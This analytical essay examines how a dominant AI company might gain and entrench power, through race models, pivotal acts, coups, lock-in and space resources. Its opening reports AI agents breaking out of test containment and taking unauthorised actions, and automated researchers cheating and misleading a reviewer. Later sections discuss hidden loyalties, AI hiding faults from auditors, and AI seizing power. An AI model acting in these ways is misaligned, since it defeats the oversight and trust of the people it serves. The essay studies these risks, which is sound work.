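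Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about its own models' intrusions. Its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the behaviour, but says that the most worrying behaviour is still hard to find in advance and that monitoring gets harder as models improve.

The incidents all happened during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that its models were deliberately running without their usual cyber safeguards. The incidents are therefore weak evidence of how often released products would behave this way, and the damage was small. They are more worrying as evidence about containment. In the three cases Anthropic reported in July, a misconfiguration in a third party's test environment let the models reach the internet. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude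 Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions there.

Reuters reported in September 2026, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. It is encouraging that OpenAI gave up revenue from a new model in the middle of a close race. But a company can still use a shelved model in-house, where a leader would most want its best AI to do alignment research. It is risky to give that research to a model that cannot be trusted with customers' work.

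Chen and colleagues also found that the automated researchers cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score, but in eight attempts the agent misled the reviewer about a forbidden plan. None of the methods that the study reported as successes came from cheating. However, the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, both did the research and confirmed the cheating. A more capable researcher that wanted to hide a fault in its successor might get past such a check.

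A company that became the sole developer would no longer face pressure to skip safety precautions, but it would still need to know which precautions matter. If it wrongly believed its AI was safe, it might not use its lead for safety at all.

### Matched rivals or time for safety

In the race model, if the two leading teams are exactly level and know it, the winner has no lead to use for caution, so its safety level is zero. This is an extreme case of the tension Cotra describes on Planned Obsolescence between limiting any one company's power and leaving time for alignment. She adds that a balance between developers would be hard to engineer precisely.

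Under the same model, developers could be careful without one of them dominating. When enmity is 0.2, a lead of 0.2 is enough for complete safety. Armstrong and his co-authors suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. A verified agreement to slow down would help more, because even developers that were exactly level could then take their time.

Without such an agreement, a lead long enough for one company to make its AI safe could also give it enormous power. Suppose safety work takes a year, the lower end of Amodei's estimate, and AI research runs at ten times today's pace. A company with a year's lead would then be ahead of its rivals by what would take ten years at today's pace. It could stop for the year to work on safety, but its rivals would catch up and its power over them would fade. If it kept advancing its AI instead, it would keep that power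 but lose the time for safety work, and rivals that far behind could do little to stop it.

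## Using wealth and AI labour against existential risk

A company that made its own AI safe would still face dangers it had not created. A careless rival could release a dangerous system a few months later, and terrorists could use another developer's AI to design a pathogen or attack a power grid. Nuclear war would also remain possible. To reduce these risks, the company could give others better defences, pay for research and institutions, win over voters and governments, or stop other developers by force. It would need trust as well as money to persuade a government to close a laboratory.

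### When to deploy and when to wait

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy who now works at Anthropic, analysed what he called the AI deployment problem, in which a developer has to decide how and when to deploy powerful AI without knowing how safe it is or how close others are to deploying their own. Karnofsky imagined a company called Magma that expects to be able to build transformative AI within a year. It then has between six months and two years before anyone else is likely to deploy something comparable. An outside agency, IAIA, tracks AI projects and tries to stop dangerous ones. Karnofsky assumed that Magma and IAIA both want a good outcome for humanity and trust each other.

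If Magma deploys its AI, the AI might pursue the wrong goals and take control away from people, which Karnofsky calls action risk. If Magma waits, a less careful developer might deploy first, which he calls inaction risk.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that deploying today carries a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, and that six more months of safety work would halve it. A rival has a 30 per cent chance of deploying during those months, with a 40 per cent risk of catastrophe. If whoever deploys first settles the matter, the total risk from waiting is:

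0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 10% = 19%

Magma should therefore wait, but only by a small margin. If the rival's chance of going first were above one in three, Magma would do better to deploy today. But if the rival's AI carried only a 20 per cent risk, waiting would be at least as good as deploying today, however likely the rival was to go first. The decision can therefore depend on how careless Magma thinks its rivals are. Karnofsky warns that a developer may be biased towards thinking the world is better off if it acts first.

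The calculation also assumes that a safe deployment ends the danger from rivals. If Magma's AI could do nothing to stop a careless rival later, rushing to deploy it would add the risk from Magma's AI without removing the risk from the rival's.

Karnofsky proposes that, until Magma trusts its AI, it concentrate on alignment and guard its model files against theft. It could also make deals with rivals, including mergers or exchanges of shares, so that each has less to lose if another wins. It would publish evidence of the dangers and ways to reduce them, but if a finding would also make AI more powerful, Magma would share it only with developers it considers careful.

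Once Magma had AI that was powerful and reliably aligned, it would use the AI to protect others, and improve it fast enough to stay ahead of less careful developers. If that failed, IAIA could urge governments to suppress dangerous AI projects, if necessary by cyber attack or the threat of military force. As a last resort, Karnofsky would consider deploying AI that itself had a real chance of causing a catastrophe.

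*Discussing how to align transformative AI if it's developed*, a follow-up by two other writers, estimates how likely Magma is to avoid an existential catastrophe caused by AI. Their personal judgements were 25 per cent and 56 per cent. The first writer thought Magma would probably fail even though Karnofsky gave it good intentions, a trustworthy partner and a longer lead than any developer seems to have today.

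### Defensive AI

Magma could sell or give away AI that finds and repairs security flaws in software. If its rivals are three months from having AI that can find the same flaws, Magma has that long to find them, write the repairs and get people to install them. AI can speed up finding and repairing flaws much more than it can speed up installation. If a flaw affects a million computers and the owners of 90 per cent of them install the repair, 100,000 remain open to attack. Attackers can also compare the repaired program with the old one to learn where the flaw was, so releasing a repair can make the computers without it less safe.

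If Magma only sold these repairs, some worthwhile ones wouldn't be made. Suppose a flaw in a small company's software would cost that company $1 million and everyone else $50 million, and the repair costs $2 million. The company won't buy the repair, even though it would prevent $51 million in damage. Magma would have to give it away or persuade a government to pay.

Karnofsky also suggests offering Magma's products only to countries that let IAIA monitor their AI projects. This would give governments a reason to cooperate, but Magma would be helping to decide which countries could defend themselves. A government that was denied protection might well see Magma as a threat.

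Biological defence depends more on physical things. AI could screen orders for synthetic DNA, look for signs of a new disease and design a vaccine, but somebody still has to make and distribute the vaccine. If infections doubled every four days, one infection would become about 33 million in 100 days. A company that designed a vaccine in an afternoon but needed 100 days to produce it would be too late to prevent most of them. Detecting the outbreak 12 days earlier would cut infections at any later date to an eighth. The company's wealth might therefore be more useful than its AI, because it could pay for disease monitoring, protective equipment and spare factories before an outbreak.

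Even good defences may not be enough when a single successful attack is catastrophic. A defence that stops 95 per cent of attacks has about a 60 per cent chance of stopping ten in a row, while one that stops 99.5 per cent has about a 95 per cent chance. Karnofsky allows that dangerous AI might do catastrophic damage even in a world with several times as many resources behind safe AI. In that case, the company would have to prevent dangerous systems from running at all, which it could hardly do just by selling products.

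### The Omegas' political programme

Tegmark's Omega Team tries to make the world safer by gaining control of its politics. In Nautilus's version of the story, the team adds news channels to its media business within a year of starting Prometheus. The channels are free, carry no advertising and lose money on purpose. The team hires excellent journalists, covers local news in depth and exposes real scandals. It also pays members of the public for stories, which hides that Prometheus finds many of its stories by monitoring the internet.

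At first, the Omegas want only to be trusted. In divided countries they run a separate channel for each political faction, apparently under different owners. Elsewhere they secretly buy the most influential channels and improve them. Where governments censor the news, the Omegas comply by leaving things out, and Prometheus advises them on which politicians to flatter and whom to bribe. Other news companies can't compete with a better-funded rival that charges nothing, and many sell their channels to buyers who are secretly fronts for the Omegas.

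About two years after the launch, the team starts using this trust to persuade people. Its channels show sympathetic characters from enemy countries and investigate people who profit from conflict. Films and documentaries depict nuclear war and the famine that would follow, and scientists who favour disarmament get plenty of airtime to discuss studies that the team's companies have indirectly funded. Political support grows for smaller nuclear arsenals and taking missiles off high alert. The team also offers excellent online courses, many of them free, and arranges some videos in sequences that gradually change viewers' opinions.

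A political programme with seven slogans then gains support around the world. It calls for democracy, lower taxes, less state spending on social services, smaller armies, free trade, open borders and socially responsible companies. Each is attractive, but together they weaken every institution that could resist the Omegas. Tax and spending cuts, free trade and open borders reduce the power of states. Responsible companies, most of which the Omegas secretly own, take over the services that states drop. Democracy helps because the Omegas can influence voters more easily than they can influence an entrenched ruler.

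The people who lose power can't organise an effective response. Established industries all ask for rescues at once and compete for limited public money. The political right sees its slogans adopted by a movement that mostly helps its competitors. The left dislikes the spending cuts but welcomes disarmament and falling poverty. Most voters tell pollsters that their lives are improving. Parties that support the seven slogans keep winning elections, with candidates Prometheus has chosen.

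The team's companies then found the Humanitarian Alliance, a charity that funds education, health care and other projects worldwide. It asks those it supports to work for its cause, and many become more loyal to it than to their own governments. Its budget eventually exceeds that of all governments combined, and it becomes a world government in all but name. The team arranges coups and uprisings that remove the few dictators who resist. The excerpt ends with the question of what the team plans to do with its power.

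Tegmark explains the public's support by saying that the poorest half of humanity earned only about 4 per cent of the world's income, so the Omegas could win their votes with a modest share of the company's profits. But doubling those incomes would cost about $4.7 trillion a year, almost 60 times Anthropic's run rate in October 2026. Only a company that already owned a large part of the world economy could do it cheaply.

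The programme also depends on deceiving almost everyone for years, which would be hard for a real company that has to publish its accounts. If people found out that one company owned rival news channels, they might reject the disarmament campaign along with the company, even though nuclear war is a real danger. A company could campaign openly instead, but it would have to persuade people who knew what it stood to gain.

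### Pivotal acts

Some people think that persuasion and better defences would be too slow to stop a careless developer. Yudkowsky has argued that the first group with aligned AGI would need to carry out a "pivotal act", a single action that permanently and greatly improves humanity's prospects. Researchers who use the term would count an action that raised the chance of a good future from 10 to 90 per cent, but not one that raised it from 50 to 51 per cent, although that would still be very worthwhile.

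Yudkowsky's best-known example is using AI to "burn all GPUs", the graphics chips on which developers train their models. In a passage quoted in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he argues that no weaker act would be enough, because an AI too weak to be dangerous would also be too weak to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. Other developers would resist, and people have no plan of their own for overcoming rivals about as capable as they are. The company would therefore need AI that could do things its staff could not have worked out, and it would have to trust that AI to attack computers all over the world.

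A company could carry out a pivotal act without destroying anything. For example, it could use AI to make working computer copies of its best researchers' brains and run them at high speed. At 10,000 times normal speed, the copies would have about 27 years to think in a single day. One reader thought they might be able to monitor the world's AI projects and intervene only where one became dangerous. The company would still need AI good enough to copy a brain accurately, and it would be interfering in other people's projects without their consent.

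### Critch's case for a shared process

The AI researcher Andrew Critch objects that planning such an act does harm long before anyone can carry it out. Rivals have reason to fear a company that intends to use its AI against them, and to race to develop transformative AI first. News of the plan would spread as staff changed jobs. The company would also have to hire people willing to break into other firms' property for the greater good, and Critch points out that its chief executive might worry about what they would do to the company. He expects such a team to become suspicious of outsiders and then of one another, and to feel pressure to use its power soon after gaining it.

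Critch also thinks the argument for pivotal acts assumes, without good reason, that the developer must do everything alone. Well before it has AGI, the developer will probably have AI that can do things outsiders thought impossible. The developer could demonstrate these abilities to influential people with no stake in the industry, who could then help bring in regulation. Critch accepts that humanity may need a way to disable computers in an emergency, but he does not want AI developers to build or control it.

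He proposes a pivotal process instead of a pivotal act. Many companies and governments would each make part of the change, so no single organisation would have to change the whole world at once. His simplified example is an "immune system" for the internet, in which software becomes much more secure and a network of devices sends out electromagnetic pulses to disable any hardware that appears to be running rogue AI. One country could design the devices and others could install them on their own territory.

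Yudkowsky replied that the proposal sounded less frightening only because it was vaguer. He asked who would control the devices, how they would monitor every computer, and what would happen to countries that refused to take part. He said he had talked about burning chips to be frank about how frightening such plans are. Another reader doubted that a pulse device could work without explosives, in which case responding to a false alarm might mean firing a missile, perhaps into Russia or China. If the network monitored ten million computers and wrongly identified one in a million as dangerous each year, it would produce ten false alarms a year.

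One of Critch's readers, who defended pivotal acts, pointed out that "safer" can mean two things. A company that refuses to act is less likely to cause a disaster itself, but a disaster may be more likely if no one else prevents it. This reader thought a pivotal act was very likely to be necessary, and that discouraging discussion of one would only make a rushed, badly planned attempt more likely. Another reader gave acts planned in this way only about a 2 to 5 per cent chance of being the solution.

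Critch argues convincingly that companies should not plan to attack one another, but he does not show that governments will act in time. In 2026, AI agents broke into real companies' systems, unintentionally providing roughly the kind of public demonstration he had in mind. The developers paused some work, but President Trump rejected a slowdown. A company that relied on outsiders would need evidence strong enough to persuade governments to act, and that evidence might come only after the danger had become hard to contain.

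### The unilateralist's curse

Even if every developer wanted only the common good, one might take a harmful action because it overestimated the action's value. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) describes a group in which any member can take an action that affects everyone. Each member estimates the action's value and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. The most optimistic member therefore decides for the whole group, and the larger the group, the more likely that someone is far too optimistic.

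Suppose the action is to disable everyone else's AI chips, and its true value is −1, so it would do more harm than good. Each company's estimate differs from the truth by a random error with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Any one company then has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly thinking the action worthwhile. With *N* companies, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.84^*N*:

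| Companies able to act | Harmful action goes ahead if any one can act alone | Harmful action goes ahead if a majority must agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 3 | 40% | 7% |
| 5 | 58% | 3% |

The same problem occurs in reverse when any member can block an action. If an international agreement has a true value of +1 and all five parties must sign it, there is a 58 per cent chance that at least one wrongly refuses. Under majority voting, the chance of wrongly rejecting the agreement would be 3 per cent. Critch's shared process would therefore also be prone to blocking good actions if every participant had a veto.

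Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which each member of a group should become less willing to act alone. Members can share their evidence, although they may still disagree afterwards. They can also require a higher estimate of an action's value before taking it. For example, when the true values of possible actions vary around zero as much as the errors in the estimates do, each member of a group of four should act only if its estimate is above 1. Members can also leave the decision to an existing institution, or even to the tallest person in the group. A member who disagrees can keep its opinion but should not act on it.

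In this model, the chance of a harmful action is 58 per cent with five developers and 16 per cent with one dominant developer. The model assumes that everyone is unselfish and that estimates are as likely to be too low as too high. But a dominant company would gain from disabling its rivals' chips and might overestimate the benefits to everyone else. If its estimates were too high by 1 on average, it would take the harmful action half the time, almost as often as the group of five. It would do much better to share the decision with people who had nothing to gain.

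Majority voting would help less if the companies all made the same mistake. If they read the same research or asked the same AI for advice, their five estimates would be little more reliable than one.

There is also a case for acting alone. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* notes that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that history does not clearly support their principle. People who ignored the majority sometimes did a great deal of good. This is a good reason not to apply the principle to every new idea, but a weaker reason to let a company destroy the world's chips, because a mistake would be hard to undo.

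### Whether money is what is missing

AI companies have already created fortunes that could pay for much of the less drastic work. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation kept control of the company and held a stake of about 26 per cent, which OpenAI valued at roughly $130 billion. The foundation said it would first commit $25 billion to health research and making society more resilient to AI. In January 2026, Amodei wrote that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, and that employees had pledged shares worth billions of dollars, which the company would match.

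At the $2 trillion valuation that Anthropic briefly reached in November 2026, a founder with a 1 per cent stake would have $20 billion and would have to give away $16 billion of it under the pledge. But the pledge doesn't specify how much of the money must go to reducing existential risk, and donations to other causes, such as health research, can do enormous good without making AI safer.

Donors who hold their wealth as shares in an AI developer also have a conflict of interest. If a long pause in AI development cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, the OpenAI Foundation's $130 billion stake would lose $13 billion, more than half of the foundation's first commitment. The foundation might have to choose between supporting the pause and protecting its budget.

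More money could pay for more AI safety work. According to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, people who wanted to work on AI safety once had little to do except theorise or try to convince others that it mattered. Karnofsky now sees many useful projects with clear goals that are ready to start. Some of this work is very cheap. Chen and colleagues' automated researchers cost $960 for each 48-hour run, excluding the chips for training. At that rate, $1 billion would pay for about a million runs, although good tests would run out long before the money did.

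It is much less clear how much extra work would lower the risk. The two authors who assessed Magma's chances also estimated the effect of doubling all efforts to reduce AI risk. One thought this would cut their estimated chance of catastrophe by about 3 per cent of its existing level, from 75 to about 73 per cent. The other thought it would cut theirs by about 0.4 per cent, from 44 to about 43.8 per cent. If the catastrophe killed all eight billion people, even the smaller reduction would save about 14 million lives on average, so the work could be well worth its cost. But on these estimates, no plausible increase in the same kind of effort would make Magma safe.

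Money is least useful where the company needs authority or trust. IAIA's influence in Karnofsky's scenario comes mainly from its expertise and its reputation for fairness. If Magma provided most of IAIA's budget, other developers would have good reason to doubt IAIA's decisions, particularly a decision to shut one of them down. Magma could give the money through independent trustees and promise it years in advance, so that IAIA could criticise Magma without losing its funding. A legal duty to share profits would make IAIA less dependent on Magma's goodwill.

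Money also does more good if it is spent before a company becomes dominant. In 2022, Karnofsky thought people should already be working out how to monitor AI projects and measure their dangers, and training staff whom both companies and governments would trust. This work takes years, and a company that started it only once it had Magma's lead would have at most two years for it.

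## How economic dominance could become lasting political control

A company far richer than its rivals can lobby, fund campaigns and hire former officials, but it still has to obey laws that other people make and enforce. The government could tax away the company's profits or send the police to its data centres. To turn economic dominance into political control, the company would have to make the government unwilling or unable to take such steps. It could make itself indispensable, build AI that secretly obeys it, replace the people who might refuse its orders, or gain weapons or unusual powers of persuasion.

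Political control could also come before economic dominance. Davidson's Forethought essay on outgrowing the world describes a small group that takes over the US government and uses obedient AI to run the state and the economy. The group could then block the trade that would spread American technology abroad, which a democratic government would find much harder.

### When a government needs the company's AI

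Cotra argues on Planned Obsolescence that governments will need AI to protect people from AI, as the police need cars to catch criminals who drive. AI can now find so many flaws in important software that developers have to use AI to repair them in time. If AI made fraud faster and subtler, auditors would need it too. Governments might also need AI to filter out propaganda, and their own drones to stop murders by drone.

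As long as several companies sell AI that is good enough for auditing, this dependence gives none of them much power, because an auditor can use one developer's model to check another's. If one company pulled far ahead, only its own AI could detect what its AI was doing. Cotra imagines that people might then have to "rely entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude".

Suppose five auditors each have a 50 per cent chance of finding a hidden fault in the company's AI. If they work independently, the chance that all five miss it is about 3 per cent. If they all rely on the company's AI and it conceals the fault, they will all miss it, and hiring more auditors who use the same AI would not help.

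The danger grows if the AI obeys the company's chief executive rather than the government officials who use it. Cotra compares this to a government staffed entirely by foreign double agents. The AI could warn the company of an investigation, lose a document or advise a minister to wait, so the company would not have to threaten anyone.

The US Defense Department has already found it hard to stop using one company's AI. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) describes how the Trump administration designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in February 2026, after the company refused to loosen its limits on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's models had been the first of their kind on the military's classified networks.

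Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the department six months to remove Anthropic's AI. That was not enough, according to TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, a Polish summary of BBC reporting, because Claude was part of the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for sorting intelligence. Claude helped analysts identify possible targets, and staff went on using it after the deadline at the end of August, including to support operations against Iran. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported on a faster migration in September. About eight months after the designation, the department confirmed that it had stopped using Anthropic's AI, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*.

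The government got its way, which supports Christiano's view that a state can overpower a rich company. A federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one, although a California judge sided with Anthropic against broader restrictions. But the Pentagon could turn to other suppliers. It signed agreements with Google, xAI and OpenAI during the dispute, and Savage Minds' *Perilous Surrender* describes a platform that offers all three companies' models and is meant for more than three million people. In the single-developer scenario, no other supplier would have AI of similar quality.

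Even with these alternatives, removing Claude took longer than any developer's current lead. If AI progress were ten times faster, eight months would bring as much progress as almost seven years do now, and the government would fall that far behind any company whose AI it was trying to replace.

The dispute also shows that a company's power over the state can protect citizens. Anthropic used its position to resist surveillance and weapons that many people oppose. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, concluded that one company should not be able to set the military's rules. His point holds even if one prefers Anthropic's rules, because the next company in that position might want something worse.

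### Replacing people who could refuse

Anyone trying to seize power in a country needs other people to cooperate, and those people can refuse, resign or tell a journalist. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove the need for their cooperation, allowing a small group or even one person to take power in an established democracy.

80,000 Hours points out that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak. A company that could do something on that scale with AI would need to trust only a few executives, which would make a plot easier to keep secret. If each person who knows of a plot has a 1 per cent chance of exposing it, a plot that involves 1,000 people has a 0.004 per cent chance of staying secret, while one that involves ten has a 90 per cent chance.

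Davidson and his co-authors discuss three conditions that would make such a coup easier, one of which is AI that is openly loyal to an individual. If the military trained its AI to obey the president rather than the law, the president could order it to arrest the legislature, and the AI would have no reason to refuse. Such loyalty helps a head of state more than a company.

A company is better placed to use hidden loyalties. Its engineers could train a model that does what customers ask but secretly favours the chief executive when it matters. If that model helped build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them. The executive would have to insert the loyalty only once, perhaps years before the army bought the resulting systems.

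Researchers have already trained AI systems with hidden objectives, though 80,000 Hours describes these as very basic and easy to detect. Auditors could search for a hidden loyalty by testing a model in many situations, studying its inner workings or reading its training data. These methods may improve as fast as methods for hiding loyalties. But auditors need the company to give them access, and if the company is far ahead, they may lack AI good enough to find a loyalty hidden in its models.

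The remaining condition is exclusive access to the best AI. A company that kept its most capable system to itself could use it to plan a seizure of power, break into military computers or design weapons, while its opponents had nothing comparable. The company might then disable the army's AI even if it hadn't built any of that AI itself.

Coups have sometimes needed very few soldiers. According to 80,000 Hours, 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and only ten soldiers carried out Ghana's 1981 coup. Small groups can succeed because everyone else waits to see which side will win. A company with very persuasive AI could spread confusion about which side was winning, and its opponents might fail to organise in time. However, mature democracies have almost never had coups, so these cases don't show how likely one would be in the United States. A group that took over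 one government would still have to deal with all the others.

An executive who relied on AI to seize power would have to trust it completely. In the summer of 2026, leading developers could not always tell what their own agents were doing. If an executive planned a coup with systems like those, there would be a serious risk that the AI would fail or act against them. That risk may deter a cautious executive, but it is less likely to deter a reckless one or one with better AI.

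### Changing what people believe

A company could also gain power by influencing voters and officials. Kokotajlo, interviewed in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, warns that one to three companies might secretly choose the values of everyone's AI, and that a subtle bias in chatbots could swing an election undetected.

The bias could be small and still decide a close election. Suppose 40 per cent of voters ask a chatbot about the election, and its answers persuade one in 50 of them to switch from one candidate to the other. That is 0.8 per cent of all voters, but it moves the gap between the candidates by 1.6 percentage points. Each conversation might look reasonable on its own. Researchers could find the bias by putting the same questions to several companies' models and comparing the answers, but this would be much harder if nearly everyone used the same model.

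80,000 Hours adds that such a bias need not be planned, because a company's training choices could make its AI slightly too favourable to the company without anyone noticing. The company could also try to win over politicians individually, offering each one money and an exceptionally good AI assistant to help with re-election. 80,000 Hours considers persuasion the least studied route to extreme power and is unsure how much better AI will be at it than today's lobbyists.

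### Apex AI, step by step

Apex AI, the fictional company in the 80,000 Hours scenario, gains power mainly through dependence and persuasion. It holds three of the nine seats on the government's AI council, so it needs only two more votes for a majority, and it supplies the AI that advises the other members. The table lists the main steps, with a rough judgement of whether each would break the law.

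| Date | What happens | Does it require law-breaking? |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | Apex automates AI research and moves ahead of its rivals | No |
| 2029 | The government puts all US AI development under a secret council, with Apex executives among its members | No, if the government has the legal authority |
| After 2029 | Apex supplies the council's security, data analysis and AI advisers | No, though it creates a severe conflict of interest |
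| By 2032 | AI companies provide most federal tax revenue, and unemployment rises | No |
| By 2032 | The council's AI quietly favours Apex | Probably, if Apex hid the bias on purpose; perhaps not, if it arose by accident |
| By 2032 | The president drops a plan to block Apex's merger with its competitor Paradox AI | No, unless Apex rigged the advice |
| By 2035 | AI from Apex and Paradox filters nearly all news and government briefings | Not necessarily |
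| 2035 | The executives could take over the council by force | Yes, but they never need to |

The turning point is the merger, which would give the combined company 60 per cent of the compute for American AI. The president therefore has good reason to stop it, but the council's economic models predict that blocking it would wreck the economy and let China overtake the United States. Citizens who ask their own AI advisers hear that the merger serves the national interest. Most of these advisers are cheaper versions of Apex or Paradox models, and none is advanced enough to find the traces of bias in the council's AI.

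Even an independent court would struggle to deal with this. Prosecutors could look for an order if an employee had told the models to lie, but if the bias came from thousands of training decisions, they might find no order and no one with criminal intent. Laws against coups and bribery would therefore stop only part of what happens in the story.

As AI companies pay a larger share of taxes, the government becomes even more dependent on them. When most revenue comes from taxes on wages, the government has a financial reason to keep people healthy, educated and in work. If most of it came from AI companies, the government would have less financial reason to care about anyone else, and it could hardly afford to close the companies down. People could still vote, but elections every few years would give them little influence over changes that happened in months.

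By 2035 the American economy has tripled while other countries have stagnated. If the United States began with a quarter of world output, it would now have half, the share Davidson thinks a country needs before it can outgrow everyone else. Tripling in six years requires growth of about 20 per cent a year, much faster than most economists expect.

The story depends most on people having no independent information. Apex's foreign rivals begin their own intelligence explosions within months, and presumably some would be glad to expose its influence. Journalists, universities and opposition politicians could use foreign or open models to check the council's forecasts. Those checks would fail only if Apex's AI were far better than everyone else's or if people dismissed foreign evidence as propaganda, and the story relies on both.

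### Why such control might never end

Dictatorships have so far always ended or changed, but one that achieved lock-in would not. *What is lock-in* cites a definition by the physicist Jess Riedel that uses Bostrom's idea of a singleton, a world with a single highest authority. Under this definition, the authority's values are locked in if AGI runs such a world and those values do not change over time.

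*AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Riedel, Lukas Finnveden and Carl Shulman, argues that AGI could make an institution stable for millions of years, and perhaps far longer, if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and let it defend itself. AI could weaken each of the things that normally end a regime.

Rulers die, and their successors usually have different aims. An AI that understood a ruler's aims could keep pursuing them indefinitely, so the ruler would not need a loyal heir.

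Rulers depend on workers, who can strike, and on officials and soldiers, who can defect. If AI did all the work and all the fighting, unhappy citizens would have no labour to withhold and no human soldiers to win over. 80,000 Hours suggests that they could have even less power than the most oppressed groups of the past, whose rulers still needed their work.

Foreign rivals can defeat a bad government or show its people a better way to live, but a world government would have no rivals. Even if several powers remained, AI might let them make promises they could never break. A regime could then use threats to make another country promise to recognise the regime forever.

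An institution's values also drift as new people join and reinterpret its rules. Computers can slow this drift by storing the same information in many places and correcting any copy that changes. Suppose an institution keeps five copies of its AI's goals, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of corruption in a century. At the end of each century, it replaces any copy that differs from the majority. It loses the goals only if at least three copies are corrupted in the same century. The chance of that is about 1 in 100,000, so the goals would last about ten million years on average. With nine copies, they would last about eight billion.

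This calculation covers only accidents that affect each copy independently. If the designers described the goals badly, all nine copies would contain the same mistake. A text can also stay the same while its meaning becomes unclear, as judges find when they apply an old constitution to a new technology. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think that an institution could preserve very detailed values by storing whole minds, such as AI systems or working copies of human brains, which could decide difficult cases.

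The argument is about what would be technically possible, and a claim about millions of years can't be tested. Karnofsky had earlier suggested that AI could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, he called his discussion of this "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that no detailed technical report supported it. *AGI and Lock-in* filled much of that gap, but it assumes reliably aligned AI, which nobody can build today.

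If a company's rule outlasted its founders and no one could remove it, people alive at the time would permanently lose their say in the future. The harm to them would be the same whether the company ruled for 300 years or three million, though the difference would matter enormously to everyone born later.

### Resources in space

A technological lead is likely to fade, because discoveries eventually run out and followers catch up. Davidson argues that a leader could make its advantage permanent by using it to take something that others cannot copy, such as land, minerals or energy in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so an economy that captured 0.001 per cent of the sun's output would have more than 10,000 times as much energy as the planet receives.

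Suppose a country with a quarter of world output today increases its share to 90 per cent because its technology is far better. If everyone later had the same technology, its share might fall back towards a quarter. But if it claimed 90 per cent of the solar system's resources while it was ahead, and could defend them, it would keep about 90 per cent of the economy after the others caught up.

On this argument, a dominant economy could stay dominant even if its share of space resources only matched its share of world output. Whether a smaller economy could become dominant in this way remains an open question. Davidson asks whether a country with 60 per cent of world output could take more than 90 per cent of the solar system. He writes that one might expect it to get only 60 per cent, especially if other countries foresaw that a leader who took everything could dominate them completely. But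 the leader might be able to promise credibly to respect their independence, or whoever arrived first might be able to keep everyone else out. Davidson finds such a winner-takes-all outcome plausible but does not settle the question.

80,000 Hours is also uncertain whether arriving first helps in the long run, since a follower could spend the extra time building faster spacecraft. Suppose the leader sends probes to other stars at 10 per cent of the speed of light, and ten years later a follower launches probes that travel at 11 per cent. The follower's probes overtake the leader's 100 years after the second launch, at a distance of 11 light years, and are the first to reach every star beyond that. Whoever reaches a star second might also be able to take it from whoever got there first.

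Access to space already depends much less on the size of an economy than Davidson's 60 per cent example suggests. The United States produces a quarter of world output, but on a Forethought podcast, Davidson and the researcher Avi Parrack discuss why SpaceX could give it about 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity once the company's Starship rocket is flying. They also consider whether the United States could use this lead to lock its rivals out of space, and how the rivals might fight back.

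One company would provide most of that capacity, and it has also developed frontier AI since merging with xAI. This makes the space argument more relevant to companies. But rockets launch from a country's territory, and its government can refuse permission, seize the launch site or demand that the company act on its behalf. A company would probably have to escape government control on Earth before it could use space to make its power permanent.

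### Whether one well-meaning controller would be safer

Some people would accept a sole ruler if the alternative were many competing developers of dangerous AI. A sole developer would have no competitive reason to neglect safety. If one country held all the power, the great powers could not go to war with one another. Terrorists would find it harder to make biological weapons if only one organisation had AI that could help them.

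If ten developers each independently have a 1 per cent chance a year of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe over 20 years is 87 per cent. With a single developer with the same annual risk, it is 18 per cent.

80,000 Hours replies that these risks can be lowered without a single ruler. In the same example, rules and better safety methods that cut each developer's yearly risk to 0.1 per cent would also bring the total down to 18 per cent, with all ten developers still operating. If such rules proved impossible to agree on or enforce, the argument for a sole controller would be stronger. But the comparison leaves out the race to become that controller, which could make everyone more reckless.

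The AI might also seize power from its controller. A participant in the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone who used AI to seize power would make such a takeover much easier, because they would have to trust the AI to carry out the coup and could not easily use people to keep it in check at the same time. The coup would therefore increase one of the risks that having a sole controller was supposed to remove.

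Even if the AI stayed obedient, nobody could confirm the controller's good intentions beforehand. An executive who faces courts, competitors and a board has good reason to behave well, whatever they privately want. Years of responsible conduct are therefore weak evidence of what the same person would do when no one could remove them. A written promise would not be enough either, since Anthropic replaced its own commitment to pause when competition made it hard to keep. People willing to seize power may also be worse than average. 80,000 Hours cites the Khmer Rouge, a small group with unchecked power that killed a quarter of all Cambodians in four years.

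80,000 Hours considers some reasons for more optimism but does not find them very convincing. A ruler who could never lose power would gain nothing by torturing opponents or banning newspapers, which insecure dictators do to protect themselves. AI might produce so much wealth that even a fairly selfish ruler would let everyone live better than the richest people do today. Somebody might also take control reluctantly, to stop a reckless race. Even then, people would keep their safety and wealth only as long as the ruler allowed it.

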